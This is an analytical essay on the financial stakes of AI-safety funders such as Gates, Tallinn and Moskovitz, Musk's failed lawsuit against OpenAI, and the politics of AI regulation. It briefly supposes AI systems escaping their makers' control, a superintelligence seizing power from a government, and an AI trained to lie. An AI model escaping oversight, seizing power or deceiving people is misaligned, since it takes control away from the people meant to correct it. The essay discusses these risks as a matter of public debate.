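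The Gates Foundation Trust, of which Gates is sole trustee, sold its last 7.7 million Microsoft shares for about $3.2 billion in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*. The trust had been selling since late 2023, and its managers prefer cheaper, slower-growing stocks, so fear of AI probably had little to do with the sale. Gates kept some shares, and The Motley Fool's *Billionaire Bill Gates' Foundation Sold Its Microsoft Stake* (2026) reports that he plans to donate more of them.

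### Gates's change of tone in August 2026

On August 26, 2026, Gates published a far more worried essay of nearly 6,000 words. According to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, the three main risks he describes are permanent job losses, much more capable criminals and terrorists, and AI companions that stunt children's development.

In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) proposed new national bodies to manage the changes AI brings, and an international one that would draw on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He also wanted to reserve some work for humans, such as caring for people with dementia, and to tax robots and the use of AI. He argued that employers pay payroll taxes when they hire a person but can usually deduct the cost of a robot.

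Gates had begun to worry more about loss of control, though it is not one of the three main risks. He told GeekWire that he used to think of it as a problem for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he gave "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if nothing changed. Gates has always said less than Musk about extinction, but by the summer of 2026, when Musk was predicting abundance, Gates was more pessimistic about how AI would probably turn out.

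Gates gave two reasons for speaking up. The first was that AI had improved much faster than he expected, and that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was now in some sense a better programmer than he was. The second was that the industry was ignoring milestones it had once said would call for more caution, such as AI that escapes its makers' control.

Gates wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but didn't expect one. In interviews, he called for mandatory monitoring of every model that can design new molecules, including free ones, and dismissed the White House's voluntary testing program. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

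Gates argued that he could say such things because he knows the industry and no longer has the profit motive of someone running a company. He conceded that his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. His defense is only partly convincing, because he still owns Microsoft shares and avoided criticizing Microsoft or any other company by name. But a tax on AI use and compulsory monitoring would cost Microsoft money, so on policy at least he was arguing against his financial interest.

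He also said that AI executives were very worried in private but told one another to keep quiet, because such talk was bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". If he is right, executives believe that warnings put investors off, contrary to what the marketing theory assumes. Two weeks later, Jacob Coxon said something similar about executives' private fears. Gates told GeekWire that everyone he knew who ran an AI company was worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". He may have meant that Musk isn't worried, or only that he doesn't know Musk well enough to say.

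The Gates Foundation is promoting AI in poorer countries. The foundation says its work concentrates on health, education and agriculture, and includes an effort to make models work as well in African languages as in English. Gates expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and expects rich countries to lose jobs first. He could believe this and still fear more powerful models. But the foundation's work isn't spending on AI safety, because a better crop forecast for a farmer in Kenya, for example, doesn't help keep a superintelligence under control.

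### Jaan Tallinn's "Plan A"

A four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009 convinced Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, that AI might destroy humanity. He began funding research on the danger and co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and CSER, the Cambridge research center. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, including Musk.

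He also invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups and sat on DeepMind's board. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

This is the race argument adapted for investors, and it has its own weakness. If others would have financed Anthropic anyway, Tallinn's money changed only who owned the shares, which matters only if the owners have a say in what the company does. If others would not have, he helped add a competitor to the race. Tallinn saw the second problem when he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused company, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher who he felt would represent his concerns.

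In 2023 Tallinn's own institute organized the pause letter, but Anthropic and other laboratories he had financed did not sign it. Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining that people who worried in private avoided doing anything about it in public. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than the other laboratories, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

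Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credited Tallinn's investment in Anthropic with making him a billionaire. In a 2026 podcast, the physicist Steve Hsu told him of an AI-generated guess that his stake was worth about $10 billion, and Tallinn didn't correct the figure. His influence over the company was supposed to justify owning the shares, but it shrank as they became far more valuable. Asked whether he had persuaded Anthropic to delay releasing its powerful Mythos model, he said that he had not done so directly. He explained that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from Estonia.

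In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected extinction within a few years if people did not keep AI under control. He said of using AI to build more AI, "That process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Companies could keep using their current models during the halt. This gives a little support to the charge of regulatory capture, which the BBC also mentioned, because Anthropic could go on selling Claude while no newcomer was allowed to train anything better.

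But investors in Anthropic are paying largely for future growth, which a halt would threaten. Tallinn also praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which a shareholder interested mainly in the share price would be unlikely to do. His call for a halt is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a call for regulation from someone who might benefit from it, though it would cost him money only if governments acted on it.

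### Dustin Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, support through their foundation, Good Ventures. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X that Moskovitz had put shares in the company into the foundation. By Bass's count, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

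Moskovitz can't take back the profit on shares he has given to a charitable foundation, so the transfer largely removes the suspicion that he pays for warnings to get richer. Giving up that money is also a sign of sincerity, although he can afford it because he made a fortune at Facebook. But another conflict of interest remains, because the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and its grantees know this.

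Bass argues that METR, which Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, can't be independent because its funders depend on Anthropic's share price. He says the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which finances journalism about AI, and calls the arrangement a "regulatory capture machine" that creates alarm and then sells the remedy.

Bass is right that an evaluator shouldn't depend, even indirectly, on people who lose money when it reports bad news. But he goes much too far when he says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since a foundation that owns shares in a company is not the company. His theory is also hard to test. If METR approved of Anthropic's models, he could say the money had bought its approval, and if METR called them dangerous, he could say it was advertising them.

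### Money at stake and money given

The table lists the three investors alongside Musk and Altman. Some of its figures are whole fortunes and others are estimates of a single holding, so they are not strictly comparable.

| | Money at stake in AI | Money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Microsoft shares, part of a fortune of about $108 billion | Foundation's AI work concentrates on health, education and agriculture |
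| Tallinn | Perhaps $10 billion in Anthropic, by an AI's guess | Has paid for research and campaigns since about 2009 |
| Moskovitz | More than $7.7 billion in Anthropic, held by a foundation, according to Bass | Among the largest funders in the field |
| Musk | SpaceX shares, including xAI, in a fortune of about $1.04 trillion | $10 million in 2015, and donations to OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| Altman | No direct OpenAI shares; a fortune of a little over $3 billion | Said in 2015 that he had invested in a company doing safety research |

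Musk has the most at stake, and his $10 million gift is about 0.001% of his present fortune, though he was much less rich when he made it. Unlike Musk and Altman, Tallinn and Moskovitz have made AI safety a main focus of their giving. Gates gives enormous sums to charity, but mostly for other purposes.

Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including the energy to run it, and almost certainly less than $1 billion on safety, though he said it was hard to decide what to count. If the guess about his shares is right, they could fund all the world's safety research at that rate for at least ten years. A sincere funder therefore has a respectable reason to keep Anthropic shares, but the money for restraining AI then grows with the success of a company that is speeding it up.

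### Lending a company credibility

The more general complaint is that investors like Tallinn make a company look careful. A nervous engineer or legislator may trust Anthropic more because people who fear AI funded it, whether or not those people can influence it. Tallinn's account supports this complaint, since he now has little say in what Anthropic does but the company can still benefit from his reputation.

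His original answer was that less worried investors would otherwise have owned the shares. He now criticizes the industry in public and asks governments to stop it, which is a better answer because it makes his name less useful as an endorsement. Garrison Lovely argues more broadly in Obsolete that conflicts of interest alone don't discredit a warning, and that many of the people most worried about AI have no such conflicts.

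Lovely is right about arguments, which anyone can judge on their merits. His defense works less well for safety tests, because outsiders usually can't repeat them and have to trust whoever ran them. Governments could require and pay for the tests, which is closer to what Gates wants for models that can design molecules. The tests would then not depend on the wealth of Anthropic's shareholders.

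## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its safety claims

Musk used a lawsuit to make his longest public argument that OpenAI had become dangerous. He first sued in February 2024, and in May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had waited too long to sue. The case made public many of the emails in which the founders argued about control, and Musk had to defend his fear of AI under oath. It also bears on his motives, since someone might bring such a suit to protect the public or to hold back a competitor.

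### Turning a fear into a legal claim

On February 29, 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. In his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he called AGI "perhaps the greatest existential threat we face today". He wrote that it posed "a particularly acute and noxious danger to humanity" in the hands of a closed, for-profit company. He accused OpenAI of working in secret toward a future centered on profit, "with possible calamitous implications for humanity".

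A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant broke a legal duty to him and that he lost something as a result. Musk could not sue over a catastrophe that had not happened, so he sued over an alleged broken promise. He argued that he had given OpenAI money, advice and help with recruiting in return for what he called the Founding Agreement, under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, develop AGI for humanity's benefit, and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He said OpenAI broke the agreement in 2023 by keeping GPT-4's design secret and licensing the model to Microsoft. He compared himself to someone who donates to a charity for the Amazon rainforest, only for the charity to set up a logging company.

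Much of the safety argument disappeared in this translation. Musk made five legal claims, among them breach of contract and misuse of donations, and he could have won all of them without showing that any OpenAI model was unsafe. Some of his requests also fit poorly with his fear. He wanted the court to make OpenAI keep releasing its technology to the public, which would put powerful models in more hands. He also wanted a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI. If he was right about that, AGI had been on sale for almost a year without the disaster he predicted. (He could reply that he mainly fears what comes after AGI.)

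Musk pieced together the "Founding Agreement" from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation; the founders had never signed a document by that name. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its first reply, Fortune (2024) reported. In June 2024, Musk withdrew the suit without giving a reason, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### The federal suit and charitable trusts

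Musk sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024, with much broader claims. He accused OpenAI of breaking antitrust and securities laws and Altman of racketeering, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). By November he had added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant, and the suit contained 26 claims. A year and a half later, most of them were no longer part of the case. The main remaining claim was that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust.

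A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets for the charitable purpose they were given for. In California it requires an intention to create the trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose, but not a signed contract. A charitable trust claim therefore suited Musk, whose evidence was mostly emails. It also preserved part of the safety argument, because the purpose he described was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit.

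The other claim that reached trial was unjust enrichment, which lets a court take back a gain that the defendant cannot fairly keep. Because the amount depends on the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss, Musk could ask for more than a hundred billion dollars after giving tens of millions.

Musk also needed standing, the right to bring a claim. Normally a state's attorney general enforces charitable trusts, partly so that charities don't face lawsuits from anyone who dislikes what they do. Since 1964, California courts have made exceptions for people with a special interest in a trust. In a 2005 case, the court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the university had not hired anyone qualified to fill it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, decided that a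 donor like him could sue too. But this helped him only if his donations had created a trust. Otherwise, according to Fortune (2025), he would have no right to challenge what OpenAI did.

### The refused injunction and the $97.4 billion bid

OpenAI was then planning to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop this and several other things until the trial. The judge refused in March 2025, writing in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk was likely to succeed in showing that his donations had created a trust. If they had, she thought an injunction would serve the public. She agreed that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion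 into a for-profit company, and she offered an early trial on that question.

Musk lost his motion for an injunction but got some encouragement from the ruling. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

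His other requests did much less to support his image as a defender of charity. The first on his list would have barred OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding competitors "such as xAI". The judge found almost no evidence for this complaint beyond three newspaper articles. She also noted that xAI had not denied raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. If Musk wanted to slow a dangerous race, he had no obvious reason to ask a court to help another competitor raise money.

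On February 10, 2025, the week after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. The offer may have served a public purpose, because if the nonprofit was going to sell its control of OpenAI to the people who already ran it, a high outside bid would make it harder for them to pay too little. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its conversion.

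Musk was asking a judge to block the transfer of OpenAI's assets while leading a group that bid to buy them. The judge wrote that the bid "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". It also resembles his efforts in 2017 and 2018, when he sought a majority of OpenAI's shares and then proposed making it part of Tesla. He never proposed that OpenAI belong to anyone other than himself or the existing nonprofit.

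In April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk, accusing him of a long campaign of harassment that included a sham takeover bid meant to disrupt its business. The judge let the counterclaims proceed that August, but the 2026 trial did not decide them.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan while the suit was pending. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October, and the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept about 26% of that company, slightly less than Microsoft's share, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

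The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the plan, and several concern safety directly. On questions of safety or security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit oversees safety and can stop a model's release. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

These terms bear on Musk's original fear more closely than anything he asked the court to order. Their obvious weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the terms took effect, so the nonprofit's directors would still have the company's shareholders in mind. Musk might deserve some credit for the terms, because his suit kept attention on the conversion, and the judge's remarks about it in March must have made OpenAI more anxious to satisfy the authorities. But the attorneys general had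 their own powers and reasons to act, and California's had declined to join his suit.

Musk did not treat the new arrangement as a victory. He asked the court to undo it and to remove Altman.

### What Musk gave and what he knew

OpenAI's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), its last attempt to avoid a trial, argued that Musk's gifts had not created a trust, that he had no standing, and that he had brought his fraud claims after the three-year limit. The company added that he had given much of the money through intermediaries, such as charitable accounts run by investment firms, and so had no remaining interest in it. In January 2026 the judge rejected the motion and sent the case to a jury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment".

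Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the best account of the money. Musk donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices. (His first complaint put the total above $44 million, a figure some reports still use.) When OpenAI began, its founders announced commitments of $1 billion, and Musk had told them he would cover whatever others didn't give. He might therefore have owed up to $1 billion, and he gave less than 4% of that. OpenAI told the jury that he never kept this promise, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. This weakens his claim to have paid for everything, but it would not have given OpenAI the right to misuse his donations.

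The judge also quoted evidence that helped Musk. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private journal that he could not say they were committed to this, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, heard about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine they had paid for an open research effort so that its staff could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no quarrel with OpenAI and soon helped finance it, so he is a good witness to how the change looked at the time.

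The hardest question for Musk was why he had taken so long to sue. The limitation period, or deadline for suing, was three years. Such deadlines exist because memories fade and people need to be able to rely on old decisions. A court may start the period later if the plaintiff could not reasonably have discovered the wrong when it happened, so the dispute was about what Musk knew and when.

| Date | Event | Musk's response |
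|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit company | Doesn't reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company, which limits what investors can earn | Asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | – |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive license to GPT-3 | Writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last payment |
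| August 2021 | Three years before the federal suit | – |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | Says plans for this deal, in late 2022, showed him the truth |
| March 2023 | – | Incorporates xAI |
| February 2024 | – | Sues in state court |
| August 2024 | – | Sues in federal court |

Musk's September 2020 remark that OpenAI was "captured by Microsoft" is very damaging, because it is almost exactly what he later sued over. But he had a reasonable answer. Nothing in the record indicated that Altman had told him how high the limit on investors' earnings was (more than $250 billion), or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all its intellectual property into the company. A donor might accept a small commercial arm but object when it absorbs the charity. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos,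 according to the Daily Journal.

### The trial

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before it started, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped.

The nine jurors were an advisory jury. Judges traditionally decide claims about trusts and unfair gains, and they may ask a jury for its opinion but do not have to follow it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had indicated that she would very likely follow this jury's opinion.

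Musk was the first witness. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jurors, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also testified that AI might kill everyone unless people who wanted to profit from it were kept away. Axios reported that he said he had warned "anyone and everyone", including President Obama in 2015, and recalled that his brother called the subject "a buzzkill".

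OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested to the jury that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge, which is the third explanation of these men's conduct. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety, and whether Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies. Musk said they were, and that he thought they were all socially beneficial. Savitt then asked why Musk hadn't started another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI. Musk replied that he thought he had already started one, "but they stole it", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*.

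The reply was quick but did not answer the question. If profit makes AI unsafe, as Musk testified, his own AI company is unsafe too. If a for-profit company can benefit society, he needed another reason to think OpenAI could not.

#### "Safety cards"

Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety work. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When Savitt asked whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Savitt was using an informal name for a system card, a type of document that xAI also publishes and calls a model card.

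Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) counted this among his mistakes, along with his discomfort when Savitt confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". The exchange is limited evidence, since "safety card" is not the usual term and a chief executive can care about safety without knowing the name of every document. But Musk had spent two years accusing OpenAI of endangering humanity, and when Savitt gave him the chance to say what its safety work lacked, he offered a general argument about profit and a joke, and gave no sign of having looked at that work.

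#### OpenAI's models at xAI

On April 30 Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Musk answered "Partly" and added that "generally all the AI companies" do this.

Distillation is common, and Musk may well be right that everyone does it. It still matters to the race argument, because a company that copies a competitor's abilities reaches the front of the field faster and more cheaply, but doesn't necessarily copy the competitor's safety work. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. Musk was telling the court that OpenAI had become too dangerous to leave as it was, while xAI was using OpenAI's models to catch up.

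#### The judge's limits on safety evidence

That same morning, Ortutay reported, the judge pointed out to Musk's lawyers that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described. She said many people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands either. With the jury out of the room, she also called the trial "a gigantic irony", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

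She then kept the subject out of the case as far as she could. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about safety and didn't let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. Protesters stood outside the courthouse every day with signs such as "AI: Either We Stop It or It Stops Us".

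The judge's ruling sharply limited what Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk, could say, because his warning about the race between AI companies was close to the subject she had excluded. A fuller version of that warning would also have been awkward for Musk, since his company xAI is in the race.

Much of the testimony from OpenAI's former leaders concerned Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, said in a recorded deposition that he had deceived senior executives and sown distrust among them, and that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the crisis of 2023. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive. Five witnesses described him as dishonest, according to The Next Web, and he acknowledged having "told the occasional lie". Molo made Altman's honesty central to his closing argument. Cai and Seetharaman reported that he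 told jurors OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman.

None of this showed that an OpenAI model was dangerous. But it bears on safety indirectly, because outsiders depend on OpenAI's leaders to report what its models can do and what has gone wrong. If Altman misled his own executives, regulators have some reason to check what he tells them.

The evidence hurt both sides, because the documents favored Musk on what the founders promised him but favored OpenAI on what he wanted for himself and how much he knew.

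### What the verdict decided

On May 18 the jury reached a verdict in less than two hours. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had brought both claims too late, and Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted their finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The dismissal also covered the claim against Microsoft. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk took place before 2021, according to The American Bazaar, and the jurors evidently did not believe that he first learned of it in late 2022.

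The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. It did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken one, or whether they had enriched themselves unfairly. It also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands", a rule that denies certain remedies to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. The jury was not asked whether OpenAI is a safe company, and it made no finding on that question.

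The jury found that Musk sued too late, which does not settle whether Altman and Brockman did what he alleged. Headlines that say a jury cleared OpenAI are therefore misleading, and so is Musk's statement that "there is no question" that the two men stole a charity. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", but it was more than that, because the jury rejected his sworn account of when he learned of the alleged wrongdoing.

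Gonzalez Rogers ruled twice before the verdict that Musk had standing, but her rulings do not bind other judges, and no appeals court has considered them in this case. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it wrote that the verdict left open whether donors can sue over such conversions.

#### The amount Musk wanted

Press reports disagree about how much money was at stake. The Next Web gave a figure of up to $134 billion, while *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) used a higher one. The $134 billion matches the top of a January 2026 estimate by an expert witness for Musk, who estimated that OpenAI had wrongfully gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion, or roughly $79 billion to $134 billion in total. The $150 billion figure usually appears without a breakdown and may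 be a later or rounded version of the same claim. The "hundreds of billions" in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* is too high by either figure.

Even the bottom of the expert's range is about 2,000 times what Musk gave. All these figures are estimates of what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained, and Musk said the money should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him.

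#### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He argued that the result would set "a precedent to loot charities". His prospects seem poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned of the alleged wrong is mostly factual. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit often takes more than a year to decide a civil case, so a decision before the middle of 2027 would be fairly quick. If Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had stolen anything.

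### Public interest or competition

Musk's claim had serious supporters who gained nothing from xAI's success. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in the case. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. The group argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used that control to recruit people like them. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, had supported Musk's request for an injunction a few months earlier. A coalition of Californian charities raised similar objections with the state's attorney general without joining Musk.

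OpenAI later sent subpoenas to several of its nonprofit critics, asking among other things whether Musk was paying them. Encode said he wasn't. These people's support is good evidence that the complaint had merit, and the judge's remarks about public money also suggest that it did. Their support is weaker evidence about Musk, because they could have agreed with his argument while distrusting him.

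His promise to give the money away also counts in his favor. He offered to donate any damages in his first complaint, so he did not invent the promise for the jury. But the suit could benefit him without the money. If the court had undone the restructuring and removed Altman, OpenAI would have had great trouble raising funds or selling shares, and xAI would have had a weaker competitor. In late 2024, Meta, another competitor, also urged California to block the conversion. The remedies Musk sought would have served a worried donor and an ambitious competitor equally well, so they can't show which he was.

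Musk's timing is more revealing. He complained about Microsoft's influence in September 2020, when he had no AI laboratory of his own, but didn't sue until 2024, less than a year after he founded xAI. The stakes rose enormously when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Microsoft raised its total commitment from $3 billion to $13 billion, which is a fair explanation for the delay until 2023. It doesn't explain why xAI joined the suit, why its fundraising was the first item in the request for an injunction, or why xAI quietly gave up its own status as a benefit corporation while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose.

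Jeremy Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, wrote during the trial that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", whether or not Musk won. Musk spent three days on the witness stand, some of them under hostile questioning, and the suit led to the publication of emails that make him look grasping. The legal fees were trivial for a man with his fortune. The suit is therefore fairly weak evidence that he fears AI, because a competitor with no such fear might also have been willing to go through all this.

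Musk probably had several motives. He seems to have felt cheated, and the documents give him some grounds for it. He also waited to sue until OpenAI was his competitor.

### xAI's trade-secret suit

In September 2025 Musk's xAI brought a separate, purely commercial case against OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, including source code, through employees who had left xAI for jobs there. xAI made no claim about safety, the public or the future of humanity. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version in February 2026. On June 15 she dismissed the revised one for good because she thought it would be "futile" to let xAI try again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded a former engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about Grok, or that OpenAI's staff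 knew he might have done so.

In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Apple had just sued OpenAI over trade secrets too, so xAI's suspicion was not absurd. A company may also protect its property without a wider motive, and losing a case doesn't prove it was meant to harass.

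Still, xAI was demanding protection for its own secrets while using OpenAI's models to train Grok. It was also pursuing a third case, an antitrust suit in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. xAI settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept up its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. It would be easier to believe that Musk's concern was OpenAI's charitable mission if he had sued only over that. He and his company brought three cases against OpenAI within two years, and two of them alleged that it had competed unfairly with xAI.

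## Partisan politics and erratic conduct

Musk asked politicians to regulate AI long before he asked a court to restrain OpenAI. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", KQED reported. He called regulation in general "irksome" but said governments would be too late if they waited for an AI disaster before acting. He said he had "access to the very most cutting edge AI" and thought people should be really concerned, according to Fortune (2017).

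He wanted a public agency to learn what AI companies were doing before writing any rules. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. California enacted SB 53, the first state law on catastrophic risk from AI, eight years later.

In 2017 it was hard to dismiss Musk as a partisan. He had given money to both parties, joined two of President Trump's advisory councils, and left them over climate policy six weeks before the speech. He was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, and by 2025 he had an office in the White House complex.

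### Talks with governments in 2023

By April 2023, Musk had begun to mix his warning with a partisan complaint. He told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that AI could destroy civilization, and in the same interview accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct. He connects the two because he thinks an AI trained to lie is dangerous, but a viewer could easily conclude that he was mainly warning about chatbots with liberal opinions.

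Governments still wanted to hear from Musk. In September 2023 he, Altman, Gates and Zuckerberg attended a closed meeting held by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked who thought government should have a role in regulating AI. Five days later Musk discussed AI in California with Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute joined them for part of the conversation. Netanyahu also pressed Musk about antisemitism on X. In November, at Britain's AI safety summit, Musk called for an independent referee who could observe the leading companies and raise concerns. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then interviewed him on stage.

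Altman met even more leaders that year, including those of Britain, France, Spain, India and South Korea. He gave them much the same message he gave the Senate, that governments should license the most powerful systems.

These conversations are hard to link to any particular policy. Musk said he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could take power from their government, and that they seemed to listen, but China had published its draft rules on generative AI before his visit. Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a week before he met Musk at the summit. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. The order was close to what Musk had asked the governors for in 2017, but many researchers and companies had also asked for something similar. Altman said the order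 had "some great parts" but worried that it might slow down smaller companies.

### Musk's alliance with Trump

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million to help elect him and other Republicans. Trump and the party's platform that month both promised to repeal Biden's AI order, the main federal safety rule. Musk supported California's SB 1047 a few weeks later, so he had not given up on regulation even while funding Trump's campaign.

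Some people who worried about AI thought the alliance might help. Tegmark told *The Guardian* after the election that Musk might persuade Trump that a race to build AGI was suicidal. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Musk is not known to have objected or asked for a replacement, though he may have done so privately. He had been asking for government oversight for more than seven years, and that month he had more influence in Washington than anyone else who has warned of extinction from AI.

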